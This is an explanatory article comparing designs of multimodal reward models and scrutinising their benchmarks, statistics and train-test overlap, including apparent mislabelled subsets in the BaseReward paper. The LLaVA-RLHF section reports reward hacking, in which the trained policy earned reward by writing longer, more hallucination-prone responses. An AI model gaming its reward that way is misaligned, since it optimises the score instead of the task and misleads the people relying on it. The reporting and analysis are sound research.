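# Reward models for multimodal language models: naive, critic-based and generative designs compared

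## What is a multimodal reward model, and what is it used for?

A multimodal reward model scores how good a response is to a prompt containing an image or a video. Developers build one from a multimodal language model (MLLM), which takes images or video as input along with text, and train it on records of which of two responses people preferred. They mainly use its scores to train another MLLM, called the policy, to produce responses that people would prefer. The method comes from text-only chatbots, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It matters most where no rule can check an answer. A short program can compare the answer to a geometry problem with the known solution, but it can't grade a description of a street scene.

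Researchers build these models in three ways. One design outputs only a score, another writes a critique and then a score, and a third gives its verdict in words. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared all three on the same training data, and much of the argument over which to use depends on its results.

### How an MLLM handles an image, and where imitation fails

Most MLLMs have three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A projector converts those lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model processes the converted patches and the words of the prompt as one sequence and produces its response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an early open MLLM whose projector was a single trainable matrix. BaseReward is built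 on the Qwen2.5-VL family, whose projector is a small neural network. Before this network processes the patch features, they are grouped in sets of four neighbouring patches to shorten the sequence, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025).

The parts usually start out as separate pretrained models, so training has to join them. Qwen3-VL, the successor to Qwen2.5-VL, was first trained on about 67 billion tokens with only the projector trainable, then on more than two trillion with every part trainable. This was followed by fine-tuning on worked examples, distillation from stronger models and reinforcement learning (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) still used separate parts joined by a projector in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*. They trained a projector of only 50 million parameters to connect an existing vision encoder to GLM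 5.2 and 5.3, language models with no vision of their own. Exceptions include the 12-billion-parameter model in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which has no separate encoder and projects raw image patches straight into the language model.

Fine-tuning on worked examples trains a model to imitate demonstration answers token by token. The model still has faults afterward, and the best known is hallucination, text that the image does not support. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a parked motorcycle with no rider, paired with a question about the rider's gender. LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and a version with better fine-tuning data answered that the rider was a man.

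Sun and colleagues attribute hallucinations to flawed training data and to imitation itself. Text-only GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's training conversations from captions and object positions, without access to the pictures, and some of the conversations did not match them. Imitation is a problem because whoever writes a demonstration does not know what the model can detect in the image. The demonstration may mention a detail that the model cannot detect, which teaches the model to guess. Imitation also provides no examples of what not to write. But it cannot be the only cause, because *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) presents evidence that some hallucinated objects arise earlier, from wrong visual features and poor alignment between image and text.

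### From preference pairs to a loss

A preference pair consists of one prompt, with its image, and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The pairs contain no scores, so reward models usually learn to score responses using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952.

Let r(chosen) and r(rejected) be the two scores. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a positive strength, e raised to the power of its score, and sets its chance of winning equal to its share of the total strength:

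P(chosen wins) = e^r(chosen) / (e^r(chosen) + e^r(rejected))

Dividing top and bottom by e^r(chosen) leaves a function of the difference alone:

P(chosen wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))) = sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means maximising the product of these probabilities over all pairs. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a change of sign turns the maximum into a minimum. The loss for one pair is then

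loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the model gives the chosen response a score of 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the annotator had preferred the other response, the same scores would have given a probability of 0.18 and a loss of 1.70. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The slope of the loss shrinks as the chosen response's lead grows, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little further effect on it.

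Adding 10 to both scores gives 12.0 and 10.5 but leaves the difference, the probability and the loss unchanged, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. The loss also never compares responses to different prompts, so it does not put the scores for a chart question and a holiday photograph on a common scale. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* that their model's average scores differed between kinds of task.

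### Four uses

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) compares each score with a prediction from an additional network, the value model, and limits how far one update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't use a value model. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as generating several responses to the same prompt and calculating each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.61, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt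 doesn't change the advantages. Both algorithms usually penalize the policy for drifting away from the starting model, because a policy that drifts far enough tends to find responses that the reward model overrates.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reinforcement learning and trains the policy directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts DPO among the methods now displacing PPO. No reward model runs during DPO training, but one can supply the pairs cheaply by scoring a batch of candidate responses, from which the developer pairs a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one. Zang and colleagues point out that the alternatives for images had been human annotators or paid proprietary models such as GPT-4.

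Best-of-N selection requires no training. The policy generates N responses to a user's prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Zang and colleagues got further gains this way from a policy they had already trained with the same reward model. Each answer takes N responses' worth of computation.

The last use is data cleaning. Zang and colleagues ran their reward model over existing image and video training sets and found that low scores went with hallucinated answers, empty answers and questions unrelated to the image. Their evidence is a set of flagged examples with human explanations of each error. Sun and colleagues had earlier filtered out 30, 50 or 70% of LLaVA's training data by reward and fine-tuned on the rest. Scores on LLaVA-Bench, a test of image-based conversation, were between 81.2 and 81.8, against 81.0 for the original 7-billion-parameter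 model, and scores on other benchmarks hardly changed. Applying a single cut-off to a whole dataset also requires scores to be comparable across prompts, whereas GRPO and best-of-N only compare responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss does not ensure that scores are comparable across prompts.

### What images add to the problem

A text reward model can often score a response adequately from how it reads. When the prompt includes an image, a fluent, well-organised response may still get the colour of a car wrong, and detecting the error requires the image. However, the training loss does not force the model to use the image. If some feature of the wording distinguishes chosen from rejected responses, a model that relies on wording alone will reach the same low loss as one that uses the image.

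Multimodal reward models can learn to rank responses from the text alone. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three multimodal preference datasets, then repeated the training and testing without images. Average accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points. In one dataset, the rejected responses were good answers with hallucinations inserted, and the model without images still ranked 99.5% of the test pairs correctly, apparently because the insertions left traces in the text. Such shortcuts work poorly on other datasets. The reward models with images averaged 91.4% accuracy on test pairs from their own dataset and 68.1% on pairs from the other two.

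MLLMs that act as judges without special training can also fail to penalise visual errors. Park and colleagues took correct responses, altered only a visual detail such as a colour or a count, and asked judges to tell the two versions apart. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed on 30.5% of the pairs. In somewhat less than half of these failures, it also answered a direct question about the detail incorrectly, so it had misread the image. In the rest, it answered the question correctly but still did not mark the false response down. These failures are more worrying because better perception alone would not fix them.

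A judge can score low on a test of image use and still use the image. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, examined a common test that measures whether a judge's verdict changes when the picture is edited to make a false statement true. The verdict may stay the same because the judge ignores the image or because the edit is too faint for the judge to detect. On 22 science questions, one judge scored zero on this test but, when shown the unedited pictures, identified the response with a planted visual error every time.

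Training data are the other difficulty. Zang and colleagues found, when assembling their own collection, that public preference data are mostly text, with few image examples and hardly any video. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes human annotation as slow, costly and inconsistent between annotators. Labels from AI models are cheaper, but a model that cannot answer the question itself and has no reference answer is unreliable at judging which response is right.

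### LLaVA-RLHF, the first attempt

Sun and colleagues were the first to apply RLHF to an MLLM, in September 2023, and they ran into most of these problems at once. They paid $3,000 for 10,000 human preferences. They asked annotators to pick the response with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only when neither response had any. The reward model was a fine-tuned LLaVA with a linear layer that turned the output at the last token into a score. They then used PPO to train the MLLM to produce responses that scored higher.

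The reward model was weak at spotting hallucinations, and the policy soon learned to earn reward by writing longer responses, which left more room for hallucinations. Gaining reward by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of improving is called reward hacking. To counter it, Sun and colleagues used Factually Augmented RLHF, which gave the reward model facts that the policy did not have. For photographs from the COCO collection, the reward model received five human-written captions along with the image, and for some other questions it received a written rationale for the answer. Sun and colleagues also added penalties for contradicting a known answer and for length.

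In their ablation, the 7-billion-parameter policy scored 86.3 on LLaVA-Bench before reinforcement learning and 1.8 on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions they had designed to provoke hallucinations. Ordinary RLHF with a 13-billion-parameter reward model raised the first score to 93.4 and left the second at 1.8. With the factual additions, the scores were 94.1 and 2.1. So the plain reward model had produced a policy that looked much better in conversation but hallucinated as much as before. It is hard to say how much of the improvement in the second score came from the captions, since the augmented method combines them with the penalties. Captions also work only where somebody has already described the image, and later work has mostly tried to build a better reward model instead.

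### Three designs and their names

The reward model in LLaVA-RLHF has the simplest design, which the BaseReward paper (Zhang et al.) calls naive. The developer takes a pretrained MLLM (the backbone) and replaces the layer that predicts the next token with a reward head, a small network that turns the backbone's internal state into a single score. IXC-2.5-Reward (Zang et al.) uses the same design. Such models are fast to train and run, but they output only a score, without an explanation.

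A critic-based reward model, such as MM-RLHF-Reward, first writes a critique of the response, and a reward head then scores the response with the help of that critique. Readers can inspect the critique for some insight into the score. The weakness of this design is that a bad critique makes the score less reliable.

A generative reward model receives the prompt, usually with two responses, and gives its verdict as text instead of using a reward head to produce a score. The verdict may be a single token that names the better response, such as "1" or "2", or it may follow a long passage of reasoning, as in R1-Reward. A single token explains no more than a score does. Readers can inspect the long reasoning, but generating it takes far more computation.

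Other papers name or divide the classes differently, and the meaning of "generative" varies between them. *VideoRewardBench* (2025) uses the same three classes under other names. *MSRL* (2026) and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) use only two. The survey counts any model that writes a critique as generative, even if the model then gives a numerical score.

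| BaseReward | VideoRewardBench | MSRL | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Discriminative, or scalar | Discriminative | Discriminative, or scalar |
| Critic-based | Semi-scalar | No separate class | Generative |
| Generative | Generative | Generative | Generative |

In reinforcement learning, "critic" has long also meant the value model in PPO, which predicts how much reward the policy will get. This critic outputs a number rather than a written critique, and it is updated along with the policy, while the reward model stays fixed. Zang and colleagues train a "critic model" of this kind, starting from a copy of IXC-2.5-Reward, but IXC-2.5-Reward is still a naive reward model.

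## How is a reward model's accuracy measured, and how far can the scores be trusted?

A benchmark for reward models is a set of preference pairs whose labels the model does not see. The model scores or compares the two responses in each pair, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it favours the response labelled as preferred. Random guessing gets about 50%. BaseReward and R1-Reward were both tested on the same three benchmarks: VL-RewardBench, Multimodal RewardBench and MM-RLHF-RewardBench. A newer benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench 2, mostly concerns models that generate images.

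### Where the test pairs come from

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,250 pairs of responses, most of them chosen for difficulty. The candidates for the general and hallucination pairs came from five public preference datasets: VLFeedback and WildVision for general requests, and POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V for hallucination. Four small multimodal language models judged each pair three times, with the order of the responses shuffled, and a pair was kept only if all four models got it wrong in most of their three judgments. Human checks then cut the remaining 3,785 pairs to 932 (183 general and 749 on hallucination). The other 318 pairs test reasoning, with questions from MMMU-Pro (college exams) and MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams). For these, GPT-4o and two other commercial models wrote the responses, GPT-4o drafted the labels, and people checked them.

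Because of the filter, a score on VL-RewardBench doesn't measure accuracy on ordinary comparisons. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 67.2% on the benchmark, but Gemini models got more than 95% on pairs picked at random with the same mix of tasks. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four filter models, was right on 19.1% of the hallucination pairs, and the 72-billion-parameter version on 32.8%, both well below chance. All four filter models gave their verdicts in words, without a reward head, so the benchmark concentrates on pairs where that kind of judge fails. Naive reward models may not make the same mistakes, which probably gives them an advantage over prompted MLLMs on this benchmark.

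Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, covered more kinds of task, with 5,211 pairs.

| Category | Pairs | Source of prompts | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| General correctness | 623 | VisitBench, NoCaps | Human annotators |
| General preference | 654 | VisitBench, NoCaps | Human annotators |
| Knowledge | 630 | MMMU-Pro | Answer key, then experts |
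| Mathematics | 514 | MathVista | Answer key, then experts |
| Coding | 582 | EMMA-Coding, Image2Struct | Reference code |
| Safety (bias) | 508 | PAIRS | Fixed answer, "unclear" |
| Safety (toxicity) | 500 | Hateful Memes | Existing labels |
| Visual question answering | 1,200 | RealworldQA, SEED-Bench, MMBench | Answer key |

For knowledge and mathematics, one model answered each question ten times, and the team paired a response that reached the right answer with one that did not. Using the same model for both limits differences in style. Three experts then checked the reasoning behind each right answer, and the team threw out 40% of the examples because the reasoning was flawed. Human annotators worked on 2,421 of the 5,211 total pairs, and the labels for the rest come from existing answers.

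The public release has 4,711 pairs because it omits 500 from Hateful Memes for licensing reasons. The remaining safety questions are all of one kind, such as whether the person in a photograph is rich or poor, and the right answer is always "unclear". A model that always preferred "unclear" would score 100% on these questions. R1-Reward scored 99.6% and Llama 3.2 11B scored 20.9%, but neither figure measures how the model treats a dangerous request.

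MM-RLHF-RewardBench is much smaller, with 170 pairs. It comes from the dataset in *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), for which more than 50 annotators ranked responses to about 30,000 prompts, producing over 120,000 preference pairs for training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues drew ten examples at random from each of the dataset's categories, which are multiple-choice questions, long answers, short answers, safety and video. Each example has several ranked responses, so it can give more than one pair.

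*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, current version January 2026) provides 1,000 pairs of responses for each of four tasks. Three of the tasks are generating images from text, editing images, and producing documents that mix text and pictures. Only the fourth, multimodal reasoning, is close to what BaseReward and its rivals do. In each reasoning pair, the chosen response has the right answer and reasoning that three annotators all accepted. The rejected response has either a wrong answer or a right answer with reasoning that all three found seriously wrong.

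GPT-4o, which has long been a standard judge, scored 51.9% on those reasoning pairs, close to chance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the backbone of BaseReward, scored 47.5% when prompted as a judge, and GPT-5 scored 70.2%. Judges also favored responses with images. They were 27.7 to 49.3 percentage points more accurate when annotators had preferred the response with an image than when annotators had preferred the text-only response.

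### Overall accuracy, macro accuracy and Acc+

Overall accuracy is the share of all pairs that the model judges correctly. On VL-RewardBench, hallucination pairs make up 60% of the total and dominate this figure, so Li and colleagues recommend macro accuracy, the unweighted mean of the three subset accuracies. IXC-2.5-Reward and GPT-4o both have an overall accuracy of 65.8%, but IXC-2.5-Reward has a macro accuracy of 70.0% and GPT-4o 62.4%. The difference comes mostly from the 183 general pairs, where IXC-2.5-Reward got 84.7% and GPT-4o 49.1%. Zang and colleagues say their model leads on these pairs because MLLMs that judge in words often call the two responses equal, while two numerical scores almost always differ.

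In the BaseReward paper, Zhang and colleagues mix two kinds of average in one column of Multimodal RewardBench results. They list GPT-4o at 70.8%, the unweighted mean of its seven category scores, but weight their own model's 72.8% by the number of pairs. With the same weighting, GPT-4o also gets 72.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rises from 71.9% to 73.6%, so the single BaseReward model has no lead over these older commercial models on this benchmark. R1-Reward gets 82.2% by either method. Yasunaga and colleagues also counted every pair equally, which gave GPT-4o 71.5% on the full 5,211 pairs.

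MM-RLHF-RewardBench adds a stricter measure, Acc+, the share of prompts for which the model ranks every pair of responses correctly. Acc+ slightly favours models that score each response separately, because their rankings are always consistent. For a prompt with three ranked responses, a naive model that assigned random scores would get all three pairs right one time in six. A judge that picked a winner at random for each pair would do so one time in eight, because its choices can also be inconsistent (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A). With four responses, the chances are 1 in 24 and 1 in 64.

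Some published improvements are relative. Zhang and colleagues report a 14.2% improvement in overall accuracy for BaseReward over R1-Reward on VL-RewardBench, from 71.92% to 82.16%, which is a gain of 10.2 percentage points. The 23.32% improvement they report in Acc+ is a gain of 15.2 points.

### Sampling error

A different sample of test pairs would have given a somewhat different score. If p is the accuracy and n the number of independent pairs, the usual size of this variation is

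standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

An accuracy of 90% on 170 pairs has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 170) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. A range of two standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy contains the true accuracy in about 95% of samples. Here that range is 85.4 to 94.6%.

The 170 pairs are not independent because some share a prompt. Nearly all the Acc+ values in BaseReward's main comparison correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 46. For example, BaseReward's 80.43% is 37 of 46, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 65.22% is 30. BaseReward misjudged 14 pairs, from only nine prompts. If the pairs from each prompt were always either all judged correctly or all misjudged, the effective sample size would be 46 and the standard error at 90% accuracy would be 4.4 points. The true standard error is between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

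One prompt changes the Acc+ score by 2.2 points, and the standard error at a score of 80.43% is 5.8 points. BaseReward leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by seven prompts. Both models judged the same prompts, so the strength of this evidence depends on how each model did on each prompt. If BaseReward succeeded on seven prompts where Claude failed, and Claude never succeeded where BaseReward failed, two equally good models would show a gap this large less than 2% of the time. If BaseReward succeeded on ten prompts where Claude failed, and failed on three where Claude succeeded, the figure would be 9%. The totals are consistent with both cases. BaseReward's lead in ordinary accuracy, 156 pairs against 140, is more reliable.

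Category scores are even less reliable because each category contains so few pairs. The published percentages imply 42 multiple-choice pairs, 37 with long answers, 34 with short answers, 32 on safety and 25 on video, so a single video pair changes the video score by four percentage points.

The table gives the highest scores from the final comparison in the BaseReward paper (September 2025) and from *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. It also includes GPT-4o as an older reference point. Some trial versions in the BaseReward paper's backbone experiments scored slightly higher on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, with up to 93.5% accuracy and 82.6% Acc+.

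| Benchmark and measure | Test items | GPT-4o | Highest score | Standard error of the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, overall | 1,250 pairs | 65.8% | 84.4% (BaseReward, two models combined) | 1.0 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, overall | 4,711 public pairs | 72.8% | 82.2% (R1-Reward) | 0.6 |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench, accuracy | 170 pairs | 58.2% | 92.9% (BaseReward, two models combined) | At least 2.0 |
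| MM-RLHF-RewardBench, Acc+ | 46 prompts | 26% | 80.4% (BaseReward) | 5.8 |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, by task | 1,000 pairs per task | 52–65% | 74–80% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 1.3–1.4 |

Hu and colleagues present each pair in both orders and count the two verdicts as separate data points. This protects well against position bias, because a judge that always picked the first response would score exactly 50%. But it doesn't double the evidence, because a pair that is hard in one order is usually hard in the other. The standard errors in the table therefore assume 1,000 observations for each task.

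The formula accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test items. Retraining the same reward model with a different random seed would also change its score, so a difference of one or two points between two variants on VL-RewardBench is weak evidence that one is better.

### Subsets that do not match

Readers can check whether published subset scores fit the subset sizes, because a percentage of a known number of pairs can take only certain values. IXC-2.5-Reward's scores on VL-RewardBench fit, and correspond to 155 of 183 general pairs, 468 of 749 hallucination pairs and 200 of 318 reasoning pairs. The total, 823 of 1,250, gives the reported 65.8%.

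BaseReward's scores do not match the benchmark's original subset sizes. The September 2025 version of the paper reports 68.55% for general, 92.19% for hallucination and 81.82% for reasoning, but no whole number of correct pairs gives 68.55% of the 183 general pairs or 92.19% of the 749 hallucination pairs. With the original sizes, the three scores would combine to an overall accuracy of 86.1%, but the paper reports 82.16%. Subset sizes of 318, 448 and 484 fit all four scores exactly, giving 218 + 413 + 396 = 1,027 correct pairs, which is 82.16% of 1,250.

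The same method recovers the sizes behind other rows:

| Label | Original benchmark and IXC-2.5-Reward | BaseReward, reward-head experiments | BaseReward, final results | R1-Reward, same final table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 183 | 484 | 318 | 484 |
| Hallucination | 749 | 448 | 448 | 448 |
| Reasoning | 318 | 318 | 484 | 318 |

The general and hallucination subsets total 932 pairs under either division, so the evaluation apparently misclassified about 301 hallucination pairs as general. Separately, the general and reasoning labels seem to have been swapped in BaseReward's final row.

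Because of the swapped labels, the table shows BaseReward beating R1-Reward by 17.0 points on reasoning and 4.7 on general questions. With BaseReward's two scores switched back, its lead is 3.8 points on reasoning and 18.0 on general questions. IXC-2.5-Reward seems to beat BaseReward on general questions by 84.7% to 68.55%, but the second figure is almost certainly a reasoning score. The paper's comparison of the three designs also swaps R1-Reward's general and reasoning scores, a smaller error because they are only a point apart.

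The grouping doesn't affect overall accuracy, which counts all 1,250 pairs equally, but it can change macro accuracy. If the group of 484 includes all 183 of the original general pairs, BaseReward's macro accuracy under the original division could be anywhere from about 72 to 84%, depending on where its errors fall, compared with the reported 80.85%. Even the low end is above IXC-2.5-Reward's 70.0%, though the lead might be 2 points instead of 11.

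### Training and test data from the same sources

Reward models may also have been trained on the same pairs used to test them. VL-RewardBench's general and hallucination pairs come from five datasets that developers commonly use for training. Zang and colleagues trained IXC-2.5-Reward on three of them (WildVision, VLFeedback and RLAIF-V). The 200,000 training pairs in *R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) come from public datasets, including VLFeedback, RLHF-V and MM-RLHF. BaseReward's training data include all 200,000 of those pairs as well as RLAIF-V, and its paper describes no check for overlap with the benchmarks.

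MM-RLHF-RewardBench has a more direct problem, because its test prompts are a random sample of MM-RLHF, which is part of the training data for R1-Reward and BaseReward. Unless the developers removed those prompts first, both models were trained on them.

Zhang and colleagues trained a naive reward model on one dataset at a time, which gives some idea of how overlap between training and test data affects scores. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, the model scored 89.4% when trained on the R1-Reward data, which include MM-RLHF, and 72.4% when trained on RLAIF-V. But it scored 82.3% when trained only on text preferences from UltraFeedback, which cannot have included the test images. R1-Reward itself, trained on the same 200,000 pairs as the 89.4% model, scored 80.6%. So a reward model can score above 80% without any overlap, and training on MM-RLHF does not guarantee a higher score. The seven-point gap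 between the naive models trained on the R1-Reward data and on UltraFeedback could come from memorising pairs or from learning the general preferences of the MM-RLHF annotators.

Scores on the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench are similarly hard to interpret. Training on RLAIF-V, one of the benchmark's sources, gave 92.4% accuracy, while the four text-only datasets tested in detail gave at most 62.6%. But training on MMPR, which is not a named source, gave 95.5%, so a high score may not require exact copies of the test pairs in the training data. POVID's rejected responses are reference descriptions with errors inserted, and *The Devil Is in the Details* showed that reward models can detect such insertions from the wording alone. A model that learned this shortcut from one dataset could use it on test pairs made in a similar way.

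Multimodal RewardBench is less exposed to overlap with training data because Yasunaga and colleagues generated new responses for its general, knowledge and mathematics categories. Those exact pairs could not have been in older preference datasets, although the questions and images were public. BaseReward leads GPT-4o by 16.4 points on VL-RewardBench but has no lead on Multimodal RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of coding examples in their training data, and BaseReward's 50.3% on coding is no better than guessing. Without the coding pairs, BaseReward scores 76.0% and GPT-4o 74.3%, so coding explains only a small part of the difference between the benchmarks. Overlap could explain some of the rest, and so could VL-RewardBench's filter, which selected pairs that prompted judges get wrong.

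## How does a naive reward model work, and which details change its accuracy?

A naive reward model scores each response in a single pass. Its designers have to choose how to turn the backbone's internal state into a number, which parts of the backbone to train, which backbone to start from, and whether to combine several models. Zhang and colleagues tested most of these choices while developing BaseReward, but they report only one run of each version, so some of the differences they found may be due to chance.

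### From hidden states to a score

The simplest published example is IXC-2.5-Reward (January 2025), which Zang and colleagues built from InternLM-XComposer2.5, an MLLM with about 7 billion parameters. For each token of the image, prompt and response, the backbone computes a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that represents the token and what came before it. In place of the final linear layer, Zang and colleagues put a score head, which takes h, the average of the hidden states of all tokens, and outputs a single number. For a linear head with weights w and a constant b, the calculation is

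r = w · h + b

Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with batches of 256 pairs and a learning rate of 0.00001, and updates only the language model and the score head. The vision encoder and the projector stay frozen because they already convert images into a form that the language model can use, so training needs only preference pairs. However, preference training cannot correct flaws in the frozen encoder. If two images produce nearly the same features, the reward model will have trouble telling them apart however many pairs it trains on.

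In *Skywork-VL Reward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the output layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with one fully connected layer, which takes the hidden state at the last token of the response instead of an average. Each hidden state has 3,584 numbers, so the new layer has only about 3,600 of the model's 7 billion parameters. They froze the vision encoder but trained the projector. They trained first on multimodal pairs alone, then added text-only pairs and cut the learning rate to a tenth.

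| | IXC-2.5-Reward | Skywork-VL Reward | BaseReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | InternLM-XComposer2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Head | Score head in place of the output layer | One linear layer | Two layers with SiLU |
| Input to the head | Average over all tokens | Last token | Not specified |
| Frozen parts | Vision encoder, projector | Vision encoder | Not specified |
| Training pairs | Not specified | About 190,000 | 2.8 million |
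| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00001, then 0.000001 | 0.000003 |
| VL-RewardBench, overall | 65.8% | 73.1% | 82.2% |

The three models differ in too many ways to tell from their scores which choice mattered. Wang and colleagues tested IXC-2.5-Reward themselves, without retraining it, and got 66.3% overall, close to the published 65.8%. On the general pairs they got 80.3%, which is about eight pairs below the published 84.7%. In their tests, Skywork-VL Reward did better than IXC-2.5-Reward on hallucination (80.0% against 65.3%) and worse on general questions (66.0% against 80.3%).

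### Which hidden states to use

Most language models process a sequence from left to right, so each hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. Only the hidden state at the last token can therefore reflect the complete response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe as using the output at the final token to compute the loss and discarding all other outputs during both training and inference.

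Averaging over all tokens makes the score depend partly on a response's length, whatever the response says. Suppose the image and prompt take up 1,000 tokens and each response 100. The hidden states of the image and prompt are the same for both responses, so with a linear head their contribution cancels when the loss subtracts one score from the other. The responses make up only about 9% of each average, but larger weights in the head can compensate for that. If one response instead has 300 tokens, the image and prompt make up 77% of its average, compared with 91% for the shorter response, so their contributions no longer cancel.

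The choice between using the last token and averaging over tokens may not matter much. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared several options on Molmo2-4B, a smaller MLLM. Mean accuracy over six benchmarks was 64.8% with the last token, 64.6% with averaging, and 62.7 to 63.4% with combinations of the first and last tokens. The averaging covered only the tokens of each response, not the image or prompt, and the model scores several responses in one pass, so the result may not apply exactly to IXC-2.5-Reward.

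The choice of layer for the hidden states made a larger difference in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which froze the whole backbone, a Qwen3-VL model, and trained only a linear head. Taking the hidden states from an intermediate layer instead of the last one raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points in the 4-billion-parameter model. The best layer was four below the top in the 2-billion-parameter model and twelve below in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models. One plausible reason is that the top layers specialise in predicting the next token, which is a different task from judging a response. If so, the advantage should shrink when training can also change the top layers, as in IXC-2.5-Reward and Skywork-VL Reward.

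A frozen language model also limits what the head can learn from ordinary preference pairs. Using 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a dataset of AI-labelled preferences, Li, Fan and colleagues raised accuracy by 11 points, to 61.3%, by training the backbone as well as the head. So freezing the vision encoder seems a reasonable way to reduce training compute, but freezing the language model is riskier.

### The shape of the reward head

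BaseReward's main architectural change is a larger head. A two-layer head first converts the hidden state h into an intermediate list of numbers, applies an activation function f to each of them, and then combines the results into a score:

r = w₂ · f(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The activation function makes the head more flexible. Without it, the two linear layers would be equivalent to one, because multiplying by W₁ and then by w₂ has the same effect as multiplying by a single list of weights. Tanh squeezes every number to between −1 and 1, turning 3 and 6 into 0.995 and 1.000. SiLU, which multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, turns them into 2.86 and 5.99. SiLU therefore preserves differences between large positive values that Tanh almost erases.

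Zhang and colleagues trained seven heads on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the same data, about 200,000 preference pairs:

| Reward head | VL-RewardBench, overall | VL-RewardBench, hallucination | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | 71.2% | 67.4% | 87.1% |
| Two layers, no activation | 71.7% | 68.8% | 90.0% |
| Two layers, Tanh | 74.8% | 76.7% | 90.1% |
| Two layers, SiLU | 76.5% | 79.7% | 92.9% |
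| Three layers, SiLU | 71.4% | 67.2% | 90.6% |
| Four layers, SiLU | 69.1% | 63.4% | 88.2% |
| Five layers, SiLU | 73.5% | 73.2% | 88.8% |

They conclude that two layers with SiLU are best and that a single linear layer is worst. But on VL-RewardBench, the four-layer head did worse than the linear one. Depth also doesn't easily explain the results, because accuracy falls by 5.1 points from two layers to three and by 2.3 from three to four, then rises by 4.4 from four to five. If extra layers made the head harder to train, the five-layer head should have done worst.

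Chance differences between training runs could produce a pattern like this. The two heads without an activation can represent the same functions, but their scores on MM-RLHF-RewardBench differ by 2.9 points, or five of 170 pairs. An extra layer can change training even when it adds no flexibility, so this gap is not purely noise, but it shows how easily a difference of a few points can arise.

Zhang and colleagues also seem to have used the winning set-up in two other experiments. In their comparison of datasets, its subset scores imply 76.4% on VL-RewardBench, almost the same as before, but it scored 89.4% instead of 92.9% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. In their comparison of backbones, it scored 79.8% on VL-RewardBench and 93.5% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. The three VL-RewardBench results have a standard deviation of 1.9 points. With that much variation, the best and worst of seven equally good heads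 would differ by about 5 points on average, compared with 7.4 points in the table. So the choice of head may have a real effect, but one run per head can't show how large it is or which heads really differ. Training each head with three to five random seeds would answer the question.

Most of the variation comes from the hallucination pairs. The two-layer SiLU head ranked 92 more pairs correctly than the four-layer head, and 73 of them were in the hallucination subset. Scores on the other two subsets varied by no more than 3.4 points across all seven heads. Hallucination pairs often contain clues in the wording, so the heads may differ mainly in how much they came to rely on those clues during training.

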